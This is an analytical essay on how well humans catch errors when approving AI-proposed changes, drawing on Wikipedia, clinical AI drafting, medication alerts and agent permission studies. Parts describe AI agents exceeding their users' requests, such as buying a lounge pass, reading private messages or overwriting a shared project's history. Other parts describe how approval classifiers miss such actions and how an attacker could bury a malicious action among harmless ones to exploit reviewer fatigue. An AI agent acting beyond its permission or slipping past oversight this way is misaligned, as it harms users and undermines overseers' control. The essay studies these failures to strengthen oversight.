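Patrollers on the Arabic, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias complained about both tasks. Their main concerns, listed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[EPIC] Structured Tasks*, were that the suggested edits were a burden to check and seemed low in quality and value, and that communities had too little say in how the Foundation measured quality.

Some editors on Spanish Wikipedia proposed switching off the image tasks, and an administrator asked for figures on how many of the edits survived. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide data on eswiki "Add an image" structured tasks*, the results for September 2024 to March 2025 were:

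| Article edits by newer users | Edits | Reverted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested images for articles | 722 | 32 | 4.43% |
| Suggested images for sections | 891 | 53 | 5.95% |
| All edits | 140,860 | 38,075 | 27.03% |

These figures are a weaker answer to the patrollers than they appear, because they compare suggested images with all edits by newer users, including vandalism and other edits that are nothing like adding a picture. Suggested images made up about 1% of those users' edits and fared far better than the rest, but a fairer comparison would be with images that newcomers chose for themselves.

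The figures also don't address the complaint about value. A correct picture can add nothing to an article, but a patroller still has to look at it. Similarly, if an agent rewrote "Street" as "St." in 5,000 addresses in the customer table, every edit would be correct, but the reviewer would have 5,000 more edits to check.

### What a low revert rate can hide

Like the approval rate, the revert rate doesn't show how many errors people miss. If *p* is again the share of edits that are wrong, *d* is the chance that an editor detects and reverts a wrong one in time, and editors never revert good edits, then

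revert rate = *p* × *d*.

A revert rate of 5% could mean that 5% of the edits are wrong and patrollers undo all of them, or that 25% are wrong and patrollers undo one in five. The log looks the same in both cases, but in the second, 20% of the edits are errors that readers can still see.

The Foundation's analysts give three reasons to think that *d* is lower for suggested links than for other edits. One edit often adds several links, and if most of them are useful, a patroller may leave the bad ones alone. The software counts only edits that someone has undone completely, so bad links that a patroller removes by hand don't show up in the data. On Wikipedias with very many such edits, some patrollers have learned that the edits are usually acceptable and check them less closely.

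That last habit can reinforce itself, because patrollers who check less often also revert less, and the lower revert rate then seems to confirm that they don't need to check. Automation bias reinforces itself in the same way, but here a published statistic also strengthens the habit.

To measure *p* separately, an experienced editor would have to judge a random sample of unreverted edits without knowing which ones came from a suggestion. If the editor found errors in 2% of 500 unreverted image edits, the Spanish figures would be good news, but a rate of 20% would mean the patrollers were right about quality. The 48-hour window also matters, because a picture of the wrong village can easily stay in a rarely read article for longer than that.

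### Limits on how fast people can accept suggestions

Before "Add an image" was released, the Foundation considered limiting users who might do a lot of damage quickly. There was a precedent. During a campaign to add photographs to articles, some participants had made many poor edits, and English Wikipedia had limited everyone in the campaign to 25 a day. MMiller_WMF (2021), in *Add an image*, listed four possible limits on a newcomer:

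- the number of suggestions they could answer in a day,
- the number of their edits that others had reverted,
- the average time they spent on each edit, if it was too short,
- the share of "yes" answers, if it differed from what the software's accuracy would lead one to expect.

The last of these is a clever way to look for people who accept suggestions without checking. Suppose 70% of the suggested images are suitable. A newcomer who judged them all correctly would have only about one chance in 7,500 of seeing 25 suitable images in a row, so 25 straight "yes" answers would be good evidence of carelessness.

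If 97% of the suggestions are right, as in the customer table, a perfect reviewer has a 47% chance of correctly saying "yes" 25 times in a row. The test therefore flags careful people as well as careless ones. It works worst when the software is accurate, which is also when people are most tempted to stop checking. It would also miss anyone who said "no" at random to about the right number of suggestions.

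The team planned to begin with the simplest limit, 25 answers a day, not counting skips. Designers and engineers then spent some time on details such as how to handle suggestions open in several browser tabs or a change of time zone. When they looked at how people used the task, they found little need for a limit. The busiest users averaged fewer than ten image edits a day, compared with about 100 for "Add a link".

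The Foundation closed the proposal as declined. A product manager wrote that its main effect might be to make patrollers feel more comfortable, which would be "security theater". Communities could already lower the daily limit on image tasks for each newcomer. The discussion gives no sign that the Foundation ever introduced the limits on speed, reverts or "yes" answers for this task.

One reason for declining was that editors had reverted few of the suggested images. This is weaker evidence if patrollers had stopped looking closely. A limit on "yes" answers would have been one of the few ways to find careless acceptance without relying on patrollers, but each person made so few edits that there would rarely have been enough answers to judge anyone by. The manager offered to reopen the task if evidence showed that the limit would help.

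### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

A patient's medical record is also shared data, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists all rely on it. The reviewers are clinicians, who are far better qualified than Wikipedia's newcomers and legally responsible for what they approve. Many hospitals now use software that drafts replies to patients' written questions. A clinician reads the draft, changes it if necessary and sends it.

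In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary care physicians answered messages from invented patients in a simulated records system, with AI drafts to start from. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged.

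If about two thirds of physicians missed a typical error and about 40% sent the draft untouched, then roughly a quarter edited the draft but left the error in. They may have been improving the tone or adding a greeting. A hospital that measured careful review by the share of drafts edited would count those physicians as careful.

Twenty physicians are too few to measure precisely how often doctors catch errors, and these physicians knew that no real patient would read the replies. But the result fits the findings of *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, six radiation oncologists answered questions from invented cancer patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors had written by themselves.

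The doctors in that study judged 58% of the drafts fit to send without editing. They thought that 7.1% could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and 0.6% could cause death, mostly because the draft failed to convey how urgent the problem was, which can happen even when every sentence is true. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but doctors may still tend to keep the content of a draft.

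### Notes that software writes during a visit

Other software listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, and the doctor checks and signs it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians classed 44% of these as major errors, which could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that they should have covered.

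These errors are present before a doctor reviews and signs the note. If they were spread at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one unsupported statement. Most notes would have none, so a doctor could sign several in a row without finding anything to correct. Omissions are probably even harder to notice, as they are in spreadsheets.

Doctors who check these notes have an advantage over the manager of the customer table because they were in the room, and their memory of the visit is an independent source. That memory is best straight after the visit. A doctor who signs 20 notes in the evening has to remember which patient mentioned the chest pain.

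*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) tested two of these products in a randomised trial with 238 physicians. Physicians reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. These reports can only include errors that somebody noticed, a weakness they share with Wikipedia's revert rate.

### Medication alerts

Medication alerts reverse the roles, because a doctor proposes the change and the software checks it. If the doctor orders a drug that might be dangerous, for example because of an allergy, the software interrupts with an alert. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

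Doctors override many medication alerts, which looks like the way people clicked through browser warnings. But researchers who study medication alerts have gone back to the records to check whether the person was right, which most research on approval prompts does not do. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged an average of 53% to be appropriate.

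The results for two kinds of alert show how little the override rate reveals.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has an allergy | 77% | 92% | about 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | about 69% |

(The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were not appropriate.) Doctors overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts about equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because the patient had taken the drug before without harm, but usually wrong to override the kidney-function alerts. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would waste effort on the allergy alerts, most of which were unnecessary.

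### How the settings compare

| Setting | Who reviews | What they can check against | What happens without a decision | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase statements | Volunteers, mostly ten people | A linked web page, often unsuitable | The statement stays out of Wikidata | Yes, easily |
| Wikipedia links and images | Newcomers, then patrollers | The article and the suggested page or picture | Without a newcomer, nothing changes. Without a patroller, the edit stays | Yes, easily |
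| Drafted messages | The clinician | The patient's record | The patient waits for an answer | Not once the patient has acted on it |
| Visit notes | The clinician who saw the patient | Memory, or a recording if one exists | The record remains incomplete | Partly, but colleagues may already have used the note |
| Medication alerts | The prescriber | The patient's record | The order waits | Only before the patient takes the drug |

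Expertise and access to the right information do not seem to be enough to catch errors, since trained physicians who could look things up still missed about two thirds of the errors planted in messages. The Wikidata volunteers had less expertise and worse sources, but they were also under the least pressure to decide. They could leave a doubtful statement alone indefinitely without consequences for themselves, while a physician with a full inbox has to send something.

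A backlog of unreviewed edits creates different risks on Wikidata and Wikipedia. On Wikidata, excess proposals waited in a queue and did no harm because they never reached the database. On Wikipedia, when patrollers have too many edits to check, some errors stay in the articles. A company with more proposed edits than its reviewers can handle can either hold the excess or let it through unreviewed. Holding edits back is safer for most of the customer table, but it also delays corrections. If a customer has moved and the correct address is number 9,000 in the queue, invoices will keep going to the old one.

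## Is it safer to ask for approval less often?

A company with more proposed edits than its reviewers can handle can also ask them about fewer edits. Software can follow standing rules, or it can use a model to decide which edits a person needs to see. For the customer table, a manager might always allow changes to postcode formatting, never allow a customer to be deleted, and require a prompt before any change to bank details. A model might flag an edit for going beyond what the manager requested. Both approaches save time, but they make the table safer only if they stop more errors than a busy reviewer would by checking every edit.

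### People who could set rules mostly chose "ask"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three approaches in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

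One group approved or refused every action. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out, and the other eight ran automatically. A third group began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Standing rules |
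|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than asking about everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between standing rules and the group with the model was smaller and less certain. Standing rules also did not reliably save time, although people would write them only once and might save more time over a longer period.

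The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. The 35 participants faced 245 unrequested actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133.

People with standing rules approved 67% of the actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Part of the gap could come from selection, since people who wrote a "never" rule had already removed the actions they objected to from their prompts. But this selection can't explain the overall result, which also counts the blocked actions. People with standing rules were more willing to approve, and the experiment does not show why. They may have felt that writing an "ask" rule was already a precaution.

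Going beyond a request isn't always harmful, and some people may have wanted the extra help. All 31 people whose rules required their approval for a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it. But people also approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, but excluding them slightly increases the difference, to 25.0 points. A greater limitation is that the simulation had no real consequences and involved at most 18 prompts. Standing rules are supposed to prevent the fatigue that comes with hundreds of prompts, and this experiment was too short to test whether they do.

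In the group with the model, all seven unrequested actions were sent to people for review, and people approved 46% of them. If the software had refused all ten actions the model flagged, it would have stopped every unrequested action, along with three that the tasks required. The model had flagged the right actions for review, and the errors came from people's decisions.

Requiring an agent to ask before it edits shared data helps only if the reviewer judges the edits well. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Such a rule may be easier to settle in advance than one about all messages. Similarly, a company could allow an agent to copy a customer's country from a signed contract but not to guess it from the name of a town.

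### A model of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes how asking more often could let more errors through. In this model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, the reviewer's capacity *C*. After that, each further request makes the reviewer less reliable, down to a minimum. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is

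*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, most chosen because they were hard to judge. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

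Turan's study had no human reviewers. The benefit of asking less often follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is far too optimistic, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

The model is still useful for working out when asking for approval less often could help. Suppose the same reviewer, with a capacity of 25, checks the customer table, where 30 of the 1,000 proposed edits are wrong. Suppose also that software can flag 60 suspicious edits, including 20 of the wrong ones (an invented figure).

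| Edits the reviewer sees | Wrong edits caught, on average (of 30) |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 in random order | 7 |
| 60 chosen at random | 1.4 |
| The 60 suspicious edits | 16 |
| All 1,000, with the 60 suspicious edits first | 18 |

Asking for approval less often makes the table less safe unless there is a good way to choose which edits to ask about. Asking about 60 edits is better than asking about all 1,000 in random order only if the 60 include at least nine of the wrong ones.

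The reviewer catches the most errors in the last row because, in this model, extra requests do harm only when they come before important ones. An agent that asks for approval as it works can't easily reorder its requests, but software can sort a batch of pending edits. Sorting may help less than the table suggests, because a reviewer who sees 1,000 edits waiting might hurry from the start. Looking at the other 940 edits would also take more than five hours at 20 seconds each and catch about two more errors.

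An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software asked for approval of 88% of harmless actions, such an attack had a 40% chance of being approved after 50 harmless actions. When the software asked for approval of 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100. This result also follows from the assumed curve.

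### How often should a long task stop for a check?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when an agent should pause to minimize the time a user spends getting a task done correctly. They first watched eight people use agents. These users usually checked whether the result was right, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

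Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If every step takes the same time to inspect and redo, the expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*(confirm) + P(no error) × *T**(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *t*(diagnose) + *t*(correct) + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *t*(redo) + *T**(*m* − 1)].

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *T**(*x*) is the expected time from step *x* if all later checks come at the best points. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time however often the user checks. When the user checks less often, there are fewer confirmations, but a mistake takes longer to find and spoils more of the later work.

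As an example, suppose an agent fills in the missing countries in the customer table and then recalculates the invoices. Confirming takes one minute, as does inspecting a step or explaining a correction, and redoing a step takes ten minutes. The formula gives these times, with each schedule kept up after a mistake:

| Chance that a step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
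| 80% | 8.5 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 99% | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

With an unreliable agent, the extra check pays for itself. With a very reliable one, it wastes time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the schedule and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the schedule. It shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, so the extra checks would help less with a more accurate agent.

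These participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so the human results support asking more than once. Evidence about other frequencies comes from simulations. Zhou and colleagues simulated 5,000 tasks for each alternative, placing the checks at random. Very few checks wasted time, and so did very many. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which suggests that getting the number of checks roughly right matters more than placing them exactly.

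However, checking less often can save time without preventing harm. In another calculation, an agent that got 99% of its steps right needed only one check, at the end of a 16-step task, but it would still make a mistake in about 15% of those tasks. If it committed each step to a shared database, colleagues could use the wrong values before anyone checked, and a later rollback would not undo what they had done with them. The formula also assumes that the user recognises every mistake at a check. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for time and suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent.

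### How Claude Code decides what to ask

Claude Code's automatic review combines standing rules with a classifier model. According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, actions that only read information run immediately, as do actions covered by a user's narrow "allow" rules. The software ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which records each change. The classifier reviews most other actions.

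The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, a slower one reasons about the same information. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower one reduced this to 0.4%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is present.

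The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, which makes it harder for instructions hidden in a file or web page to influence it. This design is suited to detecting dangerous commands but not wrong values. If a user asks the agent to fill in missing countries and it runs a command to put "France" in row 812, the classifier can't tell that the value is wrong, because the word "Texas" was in the data the agent read. If the customer table is a file in the project folder, the classifier may not review the edit at all.

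The classifier also missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic tested it on, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not give an agent permission to overwrite the history of a shared project.

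By default, the classifier blocks writing to a team's cloud storage until someone adds that storage to a list of trusted places, according to Anthropic's documentation. Automatic review is now the usual starting mode for Claude Code, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that no mode automatically approves an action covered by an explicit "ask" rule. Developers can share these rules across an organisation, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A company could therefore use automatic review for most work and still require a person's approval for the tool that writes to its customer database.

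### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%, but the experiment did not involve real work. The company also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action and how serious the harm was, on a scale from 0 to 10. A 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

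Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Anthropic reports that automatic review also did better at every other severity level it tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would have contained serious harm, so automatic review would have done slightly worse overall. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, automatic review's advantage would disappear.

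Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so people may have used it where mistakes could do more damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But agents under automatic review can work longer without stopping, which gives them more opportunities to cause harm in each session. The announcement doesn't report the number of sessions or any human check of the model's grades, so it is hard to say how precise the percentages are.

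Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that ran without an approval prompt. Many users had written broad rules that allowed this, and automatic review disregards those rules. That could explain part of its advantage, and a company could also get that part of the benefit by removing the rules.

The comparison provides some evidence that automatic review does not greatly increase serious harm, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm. It provides almost no evidence about ordinary data errors, because a mistake such as a wrong country in one row would be unlikely to trigger a safety flag.

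In an October update, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. The company had used its earlier findings to strengthen the feature across its products, but the published data come only from Claude Code and do not measure how well automatic review works when an agent edits business records.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March, it acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to automatic review by the classifier is "arguably a regression". Its case for automatic review depends on most people not being that careful.

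### The case for asking often

Yan's experiment is the best evidence here for frequent approval, since the people who saw every action blocked the most unrequested ones. They had only 18 prompts to answer, each in plain language, and the reason to refuse was often visible in the prompt. A small team that makes a few important changes a day may be in a similar position, and would then have little to gain from fewer prompts.

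Asking for approval often also gives people a chance to catch what a rule or a model misses. With automatic review, an action that the classifier wrongly allows goes ahead before anyone sees it. It is unclear how many of these actions a person would stop. Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they had no connection to the project and no special knowledge of it.

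The owner of the data often knows enough to spot a wrong edit. A sales manager may remember that a client is in Paris, Texas, or that a hospital has moved to a special accounts team. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions can't identify those rows, but a rule can send a whole group of edits to the person most likely to recognise a mistake. If 40 of the proposed edits fill an empty country cell with "France", the sales manager could check them in about 13 minutes at 20 seconds each. Approval prompts usually go to whoever is running the agent, who may know much less about the customers.

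Some people also want a person to approve every edit so that someone is responsible for it. This is reasonable when a mistake could send a customer the wrong bill. But a name in a log shows only who clicked "approve". A company that sends one person hundreds of requests a day can end up blaming them for errors they had no realistic chance of finding.

Standing rules move responsibility to whoever writes them. That person can consider the consequences without an agent waiting for an answer, and the company can later see who allowed a kind of edit and why. The writer also has to accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong. In Yan's experiment, 16 of the 35 people who could write rules chose "ask" for all four kinds of action, which left all those decisions for later.

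## What makes reviewers inspect changes more closely?

Once a company has chosen which edits need a person's approval, it still has to get that person to inspect them. Making edits easier to check helps, as the maze experiments showed. Other methods try to make reviewers think harder, care more or expect errors. Nearly all the experiments on these methods involve tasks other than reviewing data edits, such as flying a simulator or choosing job applicants, so applying their results to a customer table takes some guesswork.

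### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and pushes a person to think while deciding. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses this way before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

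Some participants had no AI, and others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
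| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but they reversed less than half of the drop caused by the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so people with the forcing designs probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages, they chose correctly in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With 3% of edits wrong, as in the customer table, forcing would be worthwhile only if approving a wrong edit did more than about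 eight times as much harm as refusing a correct one.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people handled the AI's errors worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that lets staff pick their favourite design could therefore let more errors through. But people only mildly disliked the forcing designs. On a five-point scale, they rated them somewhat more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), and their wish to use the system often fell only from 3.78 to 3.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

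People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing on the full task, which was to find the ingredient to remove and choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their score rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps the first group comes only from the full task.

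A later study of professionals found a similar drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but found the advice less useful. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-written plans, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

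In the customer table, the software could ask the reviewer to fill in the empty country cell before showing the agent's suggestion, "France". The reviewer would then have a reason to look at the state column. But this repeats the agent's work, so a company would probably reserve it for a few important cells, such as new bank details. Even a 30-second wait before each of the 1,000 edits would add more than eight hours.

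### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to gather more evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students in a flight simulator. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

The effect of accountability is less clear in other studies. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but this comparison was made afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose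 aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but only when they were not held accountable. Accountability may therefore help most when the machine is unreliable, but reviewers of shared data often work with agents that are nearly always right.

Reminding reviewers that they are responsible for a decision is different from asking them to explain it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested such a reminder on people who used a dashboard with AI recommendations to choose job applicants. The reminder did not make them check more. A line such as "You are responsible for this change" is easy to add to an approval prompt, but there is little reason to expect it to help much.

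Accountability can also backfire, as with the auditors who relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high. A company might do better to ask reviewers each week how they checked a few of the edits they approved than to threaten them with blame for any error that gets through.

### Teaching people how they go wrong

In the hiring experiment, people who heard that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Skitka had found something similar in a second flight-simulator experiment, with 144 students and an aid that again gave six wrong directions. All the students heard that the aid could be wrong, but their other instructions differed.

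| Instruction | Wrong directions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's directions | 3.84 |
| You must verify the aid's directions | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in these two ways, and you must verify | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the two types of error made a statistically reliable difference. It takes a few minutes, so it is probably the easiest remedy here to apply, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directions. It also did not reduce errors of omission. A student who knows that the aid can miss events still has to watch the gauges continuously.

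The students flew soon after their training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lesson would last for months. A short lesson for reviewers of the customer table could include real errors that the agent made and a reviewer approved, such as the one involving the customer in Paris, Texas. The company would also need to check whether reviewers then rejected more correct edits.

### Prompts that change their appearance

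Changing the look of a prompt can slow habituation, as Vance and colleagues found with security warnings.

A warning that never changes may not reduce errors. In Skitka's second experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid, and they made as many errors as those who didn't see it. The word appeared with both right and wrong directions, so it didn't help students tell which ones to verify.

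In a tool for shared data, the prompt's design could depend on what the edit changes. The prompt might turn amber for a change to bank details and stay plain for a corrected postcode. Changing the layout at random is riskier because people may click where a button used to be. A striking prompt also draws attention only to itself, so someone can read all of it without looking at the state column.

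### Does a second reviewer help?

Skitka's second experiment also compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, the other had multiplication problems to solve, and both were responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made no fewer errors of either type.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which people tried to detect brief flashes on a screen, and those working in threes made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. But the pairs in the simulator might also have failed because the second student was busy, or because both students trusted the same aid.

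Extra reviewers did help in Panko's spreadsheet experiment. The students searched for errors separately before they combined their findings, so nobody could leave the search to someone else.

Suppose one careful reviewer of the customer table catches 60% of the wrong edits. Two equally careful reviewers who missed errors independently would catch 84%. If each relied on the other and caught only 37%, together they would catch about 60%, and the company would be paying two reviewers to catch what one careful reviewer could. If either reviewer could refuse an edit, adding a second would also increase wrongful refusals. Two reviewers who each independently refused 10% of correct edits would together refuse 19%.

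The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision. In an ordinary approval chain, the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already approved the change.

### Planting errors

Airports face the same problem of rare targets, because almost no bags contain a weapon. Many use software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport learns how often each screener catches such threats, and the screener gets feedback that they would almost never get from ordinary bags.

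The evidence on how to keep people alert to rare problems comes mainly from laboratories. In simulated luggage searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did work. People remained more willing to report a target after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. They were no better at telling weapons from harmless objects, though, so this kind of alertness brings more false alarms.

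*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for people who approve the actions of AI agents at banks. The software would occasionally show the approver a deliberately wrong action and intercept it before it could take effect. The bank would count how many of these actions the approver refused. The paper, a working draft from September 2026, offers the test as something to consider and reports no results.

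One proposed scheme classifies agents by how independently they work. In one tier, a person approves every material action, as when a loan agent pauses before each entry it makes in a bank's system. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If records showed people approving by reflex, the agent would count as working in the more independent tier, even if the bank's software required approvals.

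Hsu and colleagues would also look at how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals. These figures are easy to collect, but a slow approval may only mean the reviewer was away, and rejection rates are a poor guide to what share of errors reviewers catch. Planted errors measure that share directly because the company knows which edits are wrong. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used the same method but planted only one command per person.

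A planted edit in the customer table might give "United Kingdom" as the country of a customer in London, Ontario. The error has to resemble the agent's real ones, since a reviewer who catches "Frnace" every time may still approve "France" when it is the wrong country. The software must also keep a list of the planted edits and block them from being committed, or the test will damage the data.

### How many planted errors are enough?

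A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval if a reviewer catches 60% of them, which is the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well.

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

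For most purposes, about 100 planted edits is a sensible target, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes about 400. If a reviewer sees 200 edits a day and one in 50 is planted, collecting 100 results takes 25 working days. Reviewing the planted edits at 20 seconds each takes only about 33 minutes in total.

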